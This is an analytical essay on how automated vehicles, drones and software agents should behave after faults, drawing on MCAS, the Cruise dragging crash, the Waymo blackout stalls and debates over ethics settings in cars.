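Cutting power is a poor fallback for a car at speed, because the car keeps rolling. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry paper, recommends that every automated vehicle keep enough power for a controlled stop at all times and have a way to stay still afterwards that doesn't depend on power. From 120 km/h, braking at a moderate 3 m/s² takes 11 seconds and 185 metres. Even after a failure, then, a car should probably always keep at least enough control to brake for that long.

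Drones are different because their operators sometimes want the flight to end immediately. A flight termination system may stop the motors, and some also open a parachute. European rules for class C5 drones require a termination system that works independently of the automatic flight controls, forces the drone down and prevents it from flying sideways under power. The system can therefore work even if all the flight controller's data about the drone's position is wrong.

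Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second, 100 metres above the ground. If its motors stop, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and, ignoring wind and air resistance, lands within about 70 metres of the point below it at more than 150 km/h. If the motors keep running under a faulty controller, it could travel 9 kilometres on ten minutes of battery. Stopping the motors limits where the drone can cause harm, but the system can no longer choose a landing spot within that area. A parachute would soften the impact but let the wind carry the drone further.

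A controlled forced landing could avoid the people below and touch down slowly, but it needs enough thrust, a reliable position and a way to find clear ground. The low-fuel aircraft that Dennis and colleagues programmed had no sensor faults, so choosing a landing site made sense. Termination is probably better for a small drone flying over farmland with corrupted navigation. The choice is much harder over a crowd, because termination makes the people directly below bear the risk to protect people further away.

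#### Stopping in place

Stopping in place requires less information than driving somewhere else. The consortium recommends it when a car has a broken axle, when several redundant sensors contradict one another, when an insect swarm blinds many sensors at once, or when the car detects a cyberattack it can't counter. In the last two cases, a function outside the disabled driving system has to stop the car. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it as fallback, because the system that would perform the fallback no longer works.

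Even stopping takes some control. ISO (2024) distinguishes a straight stop from one in which the vehicle stays in its lane. The two are the same on a straight road, but not on a bend. A car braking from 90 km/h at 3 m/s² needs 104 metres to stop. If it goes straight on at the start of a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it will end up about 11 metres to the side of its lane, possibly in the path of oncoming traffic.

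The right place to stop also depends on the surroundings. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) contrasts a car on a highway, which moves to the hard shoulder, with a damaged urban shuttle, which stops immediately. This seems sensible, since a stationary vehicle on a fast road is in much more danger from traffic behind it.

The consortium prefers that a car park outside the traffic lanes whenever it still can. It doesn't settle when the car should give up, and asks the standards bodies to develop criteria for that. Suppose a car in stop-and-go traffic loses its main power supply and heads for the side of the road on its reserve battery. If it tries for too long, it may run out of power halfway across a lane, which is worse than not trying at all.

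#### Finishing a limited manoeuvre

Some designs let a damaged car complete a short move prepared in advance. Stolte and colleagues describe one called Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICARagil. While the normal driving software is working, it prepares an emergency path with a maximum speed for each part. If the software fails, a separate system follows this path, using its own sensors to check it for obstacles and slowing down when necessary.

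This is an attractive compromise because the backup system only has to check whether one corridor is clear. The failed software loses its authority to make new decisions, but the car still follows its last plan. That plan may be bad if an undetected fault had already corrupted the software. The component that switches between the normal and the emergency path also has to keep working. Stolte and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that the end of the path is safe.

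Other designs calculate the manoeuvre after the fault. In *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving*, Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023) propose a controller that brings a car with a severe fault, such as failed power steering, to a safe state. They note that earlier work had dealt only with single, mild faults. The car has to detect the fault, locate it and estimate its type and size, and the controller then adjusts its model of the car. If the car estimates that it has half its steering force left when it has only a tenth, the controller may choose a path the car can't follow.

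A good diagnosis of the car isn't enough either. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over after a crash while a pedestrian was underneath it.

#### Handing over to a person

A person on board may notice problems the system can't detect. Under J3016, a level 3 system is expected to give up control when the driver asks, partly because the driver may feel a fault that the system doesn't monitor, such as a broken suspension part. When the system prompts the driver to take over, it should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. In five seconds at 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres under the control of a system that has just reported a fault.

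J3016 also treats the handover as a possible hazard. A level 4 car may delay giving control to a passenger until it has finished a tight curve or left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in its original form, is stricter, allowing a fully automated vehicle with a driver's seat to switch between automated and manual driving only at a standstill.

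After an emergency stop, the same regulation lets an on-board or remote operator ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever performance it has left. The operator may not drive it, so the damaged system has to make the move safely. At that speed, a car with good brakes can stop in less than 20 centimetres on dry asphalt, so a late detection matters much less. The limit doesn't protect someone the car never detects, since a car can crush a person even at walking pace.

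A vehicle needs a connection to get remote help. J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, where a person advises the system, from remote driving, where a person controls the vehicle. For example, a remote assistant might look through a stopped car's cameras and tell it that the object ahead is an empty bag. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025) designed an on-board monitor that checks whether a safe zone around the vehicle is clear and can transfer control to a remote safety operator when needed. They evaluated it in a laboratory and on a test field, using parcel delivery as their case.

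Their design assumes a fast network with little delay. If the picture reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 4 metres further on. The design also needs enough operators to handle a large number of requests at once, which a blackout like the one that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025 can cause.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a function has too much authority for the quality of its information. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be pitched too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings from a single sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed,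 killing 346 people in all.

MCAS worked as its designers had specified, but it used a false sensor reading. It could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected the aircraft with their trim switches. Checking the other sensor would have shown that the two disagreed, but not which one was wrong.

Boeing had relied on the pilots to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moved the tailplane. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight did this and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but having the authority to deal with the fault wasn't enough, because they couldn't move the tailplane by hand at the speed they were flying. They later restored the power.

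The redesigned software that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020 compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't command more movement than the pilots can counter with the control column. None of these limits depends on identifying which sensor has failed.

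This solution doesn't transfer directly to cars. Pilots can fly a 737 MAX without MCAS, so disabling it does little harm. A driverless taxi that disabled its steering whenever two sensors disagreed would have nobody on board to steer. Withdrawing authority at the first sign of disagreement works best when somebody or something else can take over.

### A choice that depends on the damaged system

Suppose a car has lost some of its sensors and stopped in its lane on a quiet street. If it pulls over, it has a probability *p* of hitting someone it can't detect, which counts as a harm of 100. If it stays, there is a 2 per cent chance that another vehicle will bump into it, which counts as a harm of 3. The expected harm is 100*p* for moving and 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 for staying, so the car should move only if *p* is below 0.0006.

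If *p* is 0.001, moving has an expected harm of 0.1, and the car should stay. If *p* is 0.0001, moving has an expected harm of 0.01, and the car should move. The decision depends on estimating *p* to within a factor of ten, and the estimate comes from the damaged car. The sensors that should detect a person beside the car may have failed, and a failed sensor can give much the same output as a working one facing an empty pavement.

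The car's designers can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the car estimates *p* as 0.0001, but there is a probability *q* that its self-diagnosis is wrong and the real risk is 0.05. The risk to use is then:

(1 − *q*) × 0.0001 + *q* × 0.05

This passes 0.0006 when *q* reaches about 1 per cent, so the car should pull over only if its self-diagnosis is right at least 99 per cent of the time. If the risk after a wrong diagnosis were only 0.001, the diagnosis could be wrong 55 per cent of the time and moving would still be better. Engineers therefore need to know how dangerous a wrong diagnosis would be as well as how often it happens.

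The totals also don't show who is at risk. Moving mainly endangers a pedestrian, while staying mainly endangers the car's passengers and the people in the vehicle behind. Anyone who thinks, like Kauppinen, that passengers should bear more of the risk will want a stricter threshold. Giving harm to the pedestrian twice the weight would halve the threshold to 0.0003.

### Principles for what remains

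One principle is that a system's authority should shrink as its self-diagnosis becomes less reliable. The calculation and the 737 MAX case both support this. But the system's own estimate of its reliability isn't enough, because the same fault could corrupt both the diagnosis and the confidence in it. The figure for *q* has to come from another source, such as tests in which engineers deliberately damage sensors, or an independent monitor like the one Aniculaesei and colleagues designed.

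A system that is still moving should also keep some authority. It makes more sense to withdraw authority one function at a time, starting with the actions that depend most on the doubtful information. For example, a car whose cameras may be unreliable should lose permission to change lanes long before it loses permission to brake.

A second principle is to try reversible actions, such as slowing down and switching on the hazard lights, before risking irreversible ones, such as driving over somebody. Stopping can also give the car time to find out more. Suppose it doesn't know whether *p* is 0.0001 or 0.0019, and the two are equally likely. The average is 0.001, so without more information the car should stay, with an expected harm of 0.06. If it can first find out which figure is right, it will move if *p* is 0.0001 and stay if *p* is 0.0019, and its expected harm falls to (0.01 + 0.06) /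 2 = 0.035. A remote assistant with a working camera might be able to find out which figure is right.

This benefit disappears if the stop itself is irreversible. A car that locks its brakes and shuts down until a tow truck arrives can't move in the meantime, even if someone finds out that it should. Stopping a drone's motors is even harder to reverse. A fallback that begins with a stop should therefore preserve some ability to move afterwards, as the European rule on moving at 6 km/h does.

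A stopped vehicle can block an ambulance or cause a collision, and the risk grows with time, so stopping is neither neutral nor automatically blameless. Suppose the 2 per cent chance of being hit in the example applies to every ten minutes. Over an hour, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent, and the expected harm rises from 0.06 to about 0.34. The car should then move if *p* is below about 0.0034, which includes the risk of 0.001 that justified staying for a short time.

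Stopping is still a good default in most places, because other road users understand a stationary car and engineers can test a stop much more thoroughly than an improvised escape. But it is plainly the wrong default on a railway crossing. If a train has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the car, the car should move off the tracks unless moving is at least as likely to cause equal harm. Designers can deal with many such cases beforehand by marking railway crossings, tunnels and fire station exits on the car's map as places to leave if possible. The car then has to determine its location, but it doesn't have to weigh the possible harms with damaged equipment.

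Software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers) can also do harm by stopping halfway. An agent that halts after deleting a company's old customer records but before writing the new ones leaves the company worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to take particular care before destructive actions, when pausing for a person to confirm is generally most worthwhile. It also asks them not to undermine people's ability to shut them down, so an agent shouldn't resist a halt even if it calculates that finishing would be better. That seems right while people have no good way to check the agent's calculation. Whoever designs the task should therefore make it safe to interrupt, for example by having the agent write and check the new records before it deletes the old ones.

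## Two fallback failures in San Francisco

After a collision in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over to clear its lane with a pedestrian underneath it. It should have stayed where it was. Two years later, during a power cut in the same city, Waymo robotaxis stood in traffic when they should have moved, many of them waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross a junction. Nobody has reported a broken part in either company's cars, and clearing a lane after a collision and waiting for confirmation are both sensible in most circumstances.

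### The Cruise crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events of 2 October 2023 from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from engineering consultants. At about half past nine that evening, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

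| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
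| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The robotaxi would have stopped short of her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay before brakes take hold. The simple model used earlier for braking and swerving gives the same result. When she entered the lane, the car was travelling at 18.4 mph and she was 6.6 metres away. Stopping from that speed on dry asphalt takes 4.3 metres, which left about a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond. The software took twice that long to issue the braking command.

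The robotaxi had also failed to respond to earlier signs of danger. While the pedestrian was walking through its lane, it sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to take care around someone on a crossing, for instance by slowing down. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't account for collisions between other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

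The car only needed to slow down when another vehicle hit a pedestrian a few feet away, as Koopman thinks some human drivers would have done. It didn't need to predict where she would land, which perhaps nobody could have done. The Quinn Emanuel report includes the phrase "insane hypothetical", and some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect a car to track somebody through an impact like this.

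### Why the car moved, and what stopped it

The robotaxi's software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. The classification depended on tracking data from just before the crash, when the pedestrian was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors. Getting out of traffic can make sense after a glancing blow from the side, and the car was designed to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. A map error also contributed to the decision to move. The car set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to intervene.

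A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, and the car reached 7.7 mph with her underneath.

The car stopped because the pedestrian's body was resisting its motion. The left front wheel spun, the software detected that the car could no longer move accurately, and it entered a degraded mode that gradually brought the car to a halt. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check worked without identifying what was under the car, much as the redesigned 737 MAX software can disable MCAS without identifying the faulty sensor. But this kind of check works only after the harm has begun.

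The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds. They saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, on slightly delayed video, and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over by then. If it had waited ten seconds, they would probably have known enough to keep it still. They might not have had to act, because a car that needs permission to move stays still by default.

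A bystander called the emergency services within about two minutes, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Information then moved slowly inside the company. Cruise first rated the crash as minor. Although the contractors had seen the car move, Cruise's crisis team did not receive an unambiguous message about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings without pointing out the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video in three of them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

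In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their collision software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. The recall corrected the pullover but not the late braking before it. It also made the cars more dependent on remote staff, since someone has to decide when a car may leave after a crash.

Koopman speculates that public anger over stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. That August, a long line of Cruise cars had blocked streets in North Beach.

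### The Waymo blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

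Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides, that the first signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing both report the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had there.

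The backlog can't explain every stop, because at least one happened more than two and a half hours before it began. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services, reports that firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. at the burning substation that had caused the power cut. They found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other crews could get in.

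Later that afternoon a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stalled cars also blocked public transport vehicles in at least seven places.

City records show the most incidents between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Cancelling rides doesn't take cars off the road, and cars returning to their depot may have to cross more dark junctions. An operator therefore has to suspend service before the queue forms. Waymo had begun returning some cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power.

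The city acknowledges that its evidence is limited. Its staff keep records to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis, and they were too busy that night to write everything down. Emergency calls were about 40 per cent above average, but most had nothing to do with robotaxis, and SFMTA finds it hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The city documented at least four incidents in which emergency staff moved stalled cars, whereas Waymo knew of two.

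### Explanations and remedies

Before Waymo gave its account, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested three possible causes: the cars had lost their wireless connection, they had rejected the remote assistants' recommendations, or Waymo had managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation is closest to the third. Smith points out that managing a queue badly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Pictures from that night show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, the car they have just cleared may be stuck behind one that is still waiting for help. They would need to free the front car first, which is hard in a system that treats each car separately.

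The jams revived concerns about robotaxis stopping abruptly. Fortune (2025) reports that city officials had raised these concerns before the state approved robotaxis as a commercial service in August 2023. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both would add permit conditions for fleets above a certain size.

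The earthquake comparison is a good one because the blackout was a fairly mild test. Waymo's account implies that its assistants could still reach the cars and were merely slow. If an earthquake brought down the mobile networks, a car that waits for confirmation might wait for hours.

Waymo says its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests, and that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and described better staffing for large incidents and a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. They wouldn't say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

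These changes fit Waymo's explanation, but they depend on people recognising the kind of event they are dealing with, and marking a blackout only helps with blackouts. The hotline was also a problem before that night. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message. A state law now requires operators to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

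No public finding has established how much the backlog was to blame. In August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service after asking how the company protects riders during disruptions. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout in objecting to the expansion. The staff replied that safe driving was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and that wider policy belonged in a separate proceeding. They found Waymo's answers responsive but did not judge what had gone wrong in December.

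### How one car's caution adds up

KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the United States, or one for every 43. Cars seldom need help at the same time, so the ratio alone isn't alarming. A small model with invented figures shows what happens when many cars need help at once.

Suppose 800 cars share a team of assistants who can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, and hardly any car waits. In a blackout, each moving car asks once every 20 minutes. If all 800 were moving, they would make 40 requests a minute, twice what the team can handle, so a queue builds up. It stops growing when only 400 cars are still moving, because they make 20 requests a minute. The other 400 are stationary, and each waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

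So when requests triple, the fleet goes from almost no waiting to having half its cars blocking the road. If each car sent a request only once every 45 minutes, the team would get about 18 requests a minute and could keep up again. Waymo's plan to reduce requests could therefore work better than it sounds, and a small increase in caution can do a lot of damage when the team is near its limit.

The length of the wait also affects whether asking is worthwhile. The earlier example of a car stopped in its lane assumed a 2 per cent chance every ten minutes that another vehicle would bump into it, and counted that as a harm of 3 and hitting a person as 100. With those figures, a ten-second wait adds 0.001 units of expected harm, so the check is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such injury in 100,000 crossings. A 20-minute wait adds about 0.12, so the check has to prevent at least one in about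 840. A junction would have to be very dangerous to justify that, even without counting the harm of delaying the ambulance behind the car.

It also leaves out the delay that each request for confirmation causes for the other robotaxis behind it in the queue. A car programmed to minimise only its own risk doesn't account for that delay. Asking for confirmation can therefore be the right choice for each car, given how long it will wait, and still be a bad rule for the fleet. Human drivers at a dark signal don't have this problem, because one driver's hesitation takes up only the attention of the people behind.

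William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that he thought giving the vehicles more authority could have resolved the jams. That is plausible at a dark signal, where the cars already had a sensible rule to follow. But it doesn't justify giving them more authority everywhere, because too much authority allowed the Cruise car to set off with a woman underneath.

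The 7,000 crossings at dark signals are weaker evidence than they first appear for giving cars more authority. Waymo hasn't said how many of them followed a confirmation, or how often an assistant told a car not to go. Waymo also told the commission that it can't always be certain a stopped car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews each stop.

### Fleet stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, according to AP. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops.

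Some cars stopped on fast roads. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one passenger said he had been stuck on the Third Ring Road for nearly two hours, with heavy traffic passing fast on both sides, and that the car kept cutting off his calls for help. Another passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. GDN Online reports that the doors opened, though some people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Police recorded no injuries. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

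If the police are right, Wuhan differs from the blackout because Baidu's cars seem to have shared a fault, whereas Waymo's each met a difficult situation and joined the same queue. If each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1 per cent chance of stopping on a given night, and the stops are independent, the operator has to collect about one car a night. If a single fault with the same 0.1 per cent chance stops all 1,000 together, the average is still one car a night, but about once every three years there are 1,000 stopped cars in the road and enough recovery staff for a handful. A company that reported only its average number of stops would give the same figure in both cases.

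The second failure came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, adds that they blocked traffic for hours. Better handling of dark signals would not have helped. Waiting had drained some cars' batteries and left them unable to do anything else, including follow an assistant's advice, however quickly it arrived.

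Waymo acted earlier when a storm approached in November 2026. It reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m. on the day of the floods. Even so, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Reducing the fleet seems the most dependable remedy, because it leaves fewer cars to rescue whatever goes wrong next. But it requires advance warning, which is available for a storm but not for an earthquake.

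### Choosing between moving and waiting

Neither the Cruise crash, which suggests that a car should wait, nor the blackout, which suggests that it should keep moving, supports a general rule. Both events became famous because they went badly. Nobody has published how often a robotaxi has pulled over safely after a collision, or how often a remote assistant has prevented a crash by telling a car to stay put. Without such figures, nobody can work out which policy does less harm overall. The two companies also used different software, two years apart, so the events don't show what either fleet would have done in the other's situation.

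Much of the evidence comes from the companies. The engineering report on the Cruise crash is heavily redacted in places, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The Quinn Emanuel lawyers interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. For the blackout, Waymo has disclosed the number of long stops but not where each one happened or how long it lasted. Those details would show whether most of the stops were brief pauses in a jam or blocked a street for an hour.

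The events do show more about when each choice is dangerous. After a collision, a car's picture of its surroundings may well be wrong, and moving can turn a survivable injury into a much worse one. Waiting a few seconds does very little harm by comparison. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any detected collision, and no movement until the car has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. This is demanding, since most cars can't detect what is beneath them, but collisions are rare enough that remote staff could normally check each one.

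At a dark traffic signal, the car hasn't hit anyone, its sensors are working and it has a familiar rule for crossing, so asking for help mainly gets it a second opinion. A reasonable design would let it ask but limit the wait. After that, the car would treat the junction as a four-way stop or, if it couldn't cross safely, look for a place to stop out of the way. The limit could shrink as the queue of requests grows. A car that had just hit something would have no limit on its wait, and its request would go to the front of the queue.

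In an earthquake, both problems could arise at once. Falling debris might strike hundreds of cars, and all of them, including some blocking ambulances, would then wait for a person to check for somebody underneath. Never letting them move without that check would repeat the blackout failure on a larger scale, but a rule that lets them go after a minute could repeat the Cruise crash. Sensors that can detect a person under the car would help more than any change to the waiting time. Until cars have them, emergency crews need a quick way to move a stalled car themselves, although the city reasonably objects to its firefighters serving as roadside assistance.

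Cars can also make both errors in the same period. On 1 March 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

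## Who should choose the principles, and who answers for the harm

Cruise decided that its cars should clear the lane after some collisions, and Waymo decided that its cars should sometimes wait for confirmation at a dark junction. Pedestrians and ambulance crews bore the consequences but had no part in either decision. Vehicle users, the public or lawmakers could make such choices instead. Whoever chooses may also have to answer for what the vehicle does.

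### Settings that users can adjust

An ethics setting is an instruction, given in advance, about what a vehicle should protect when it can't protect everything. Examples are "protect the passengers" and "endanger as few people as possible." A mandatory setting is the same in every vehicle. An adjustable one lets users choose, perhaps before each trip, within limits set by regulators. Regulators could, for instance, forbid any setting that distinguishes between people by race or sex.

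Defenders of adjustable settings argue that engineers have to manage failures as well as prevent them, which means deciding what matters most and directing the damage away from it. If nobody decides, software trained on data will still act, but people may be unable to predict what it does or understand it afterwards. With a setting, a person decides instead. Letting users choose the setting respects their autonomy, since their lives may depend on it, and gives everyone else somebody to hold responsible.

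Most of this argument supports ethics settings in general, because a carmaker or a parliament could also make the human decision. Only the point about autonomy favours letting the user choose the settings.

The philosopher Jason Millar develops that point in *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014). In his example, a car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar regards this as an end-of-life decision for the passenger and compares it with medicine, where doctors may not impose chemotherapy or resuscitation on a patient who refuses it. He argues that designers who settle the tunnel case for everyone risk similar paternalism, and that their technical skill gives them no moral authority over the passenger. He accepts that designers can't ask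 passengers about every scenario, but thinks they should ask when the stakes are serious enough, much as doctors do when deciding whether a treatment needs explicit consent.

A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, so a passenger who would rather hit the wall than the child can claim a similar right. The medical comparison doesn't extend to a passenger who chooses to hit the child, because no patient may make an end-of-life decision for somebody else. Consent therefore supports a setting that lets passengers take on more risk, but not one that lets them pass it to strangers. Kauppinen reached much the same conclusion about car owners.

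Even the self-sacrificing setting is hard to apply when several people share a car. A parent who chooses it also chooses it for the child in the back seat. In a driverless taxi, two strangers might want different settings, though most passengers would probably give the question little thought and accept the company's default.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a mandatory setting would be in users' own interests. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

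Suppose Ana's and Ben's cars sometimes endanger each other. If both cars minimise total harm, each person has a risk of 5 units a year. Setting one car to protect its own passenger instead lowers that passenger's risk by 1 unit and raises the other person's by 2.

| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car minimises harm | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 7, Ben 4 |
| Ana's car protects Ana | Ana 4, Ben 7 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |

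Whatever Ben chooses, Ana is 1 unit safer if her car protects her, and the same is true for Ben. If both follow this reasoning, each has a risk of 6 when they could have had 5. Both therefore have reason to support a law that takes the choice away from them.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to be altruistic, but it works only if the risks are fairly symmetrical. If most of the extra 2 units fell on pedestrians, someone who always travelled by car would be safer with selfish settings in every car. A mandatory setting might still be right, but its defenders would have to argue that drivers owe something to pedestrians, because self-interest would no longer be enough to justify it.

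### Leaving the choice to manufacturers

Manufacturers know what their sensors can detect and which manoeuvres their cars can perform, and they can correct a bad rule across a whole fleet with one update. These are good reasons to let them work out the details of a principle, but weaker reasons to let them choose the principle itself.

A carmaker sells to passengers, not to the cyclists its cars might hit. Competition could also recreate Ana and Ben's problem between companies, since each maker could gain customers by protecting its own passengers a little more than its rivals do. If every brand followed its own principle, a pedestrian would not know which one an approaching car followed.

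In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) propose a procedure to deal with some of this. They adapt Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two are consistent. A design team would include people who understand the technology, know what driving in a city is like and have nothing to gain from the answer. The team would use simulations to search for situations in which harm is likely whatever the car does. It would decide what the car should do in each, for example whether it may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle, and check that decision against the team's principles and the car's physical limits.

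This would be much better than leaving the matter to whoever writes the code. Still, a team can reach a coherent view that the people outside the car would reject. Burton and colleagues would ideally have regulators oversee the process. They also think the trolley problem is a poor guide to design, and expect such a team to discard far-fetched dilemmas early.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

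If the people outside the car should have a say, surveys are one way to find out what they want. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, each with 182 to 451 participants.

In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the participants gave a median answer of 85. But when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, on average 23 per cent approved. Kauppinen's case of Jerry and the sunbather involves roughly the same choice, so the view that a passenger should bear the risk even when only one other person is in danger seems to have little public support.

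People were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to minimise casualties. In a survey that asked participants to imagine riding with a colleague or a relative, the median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

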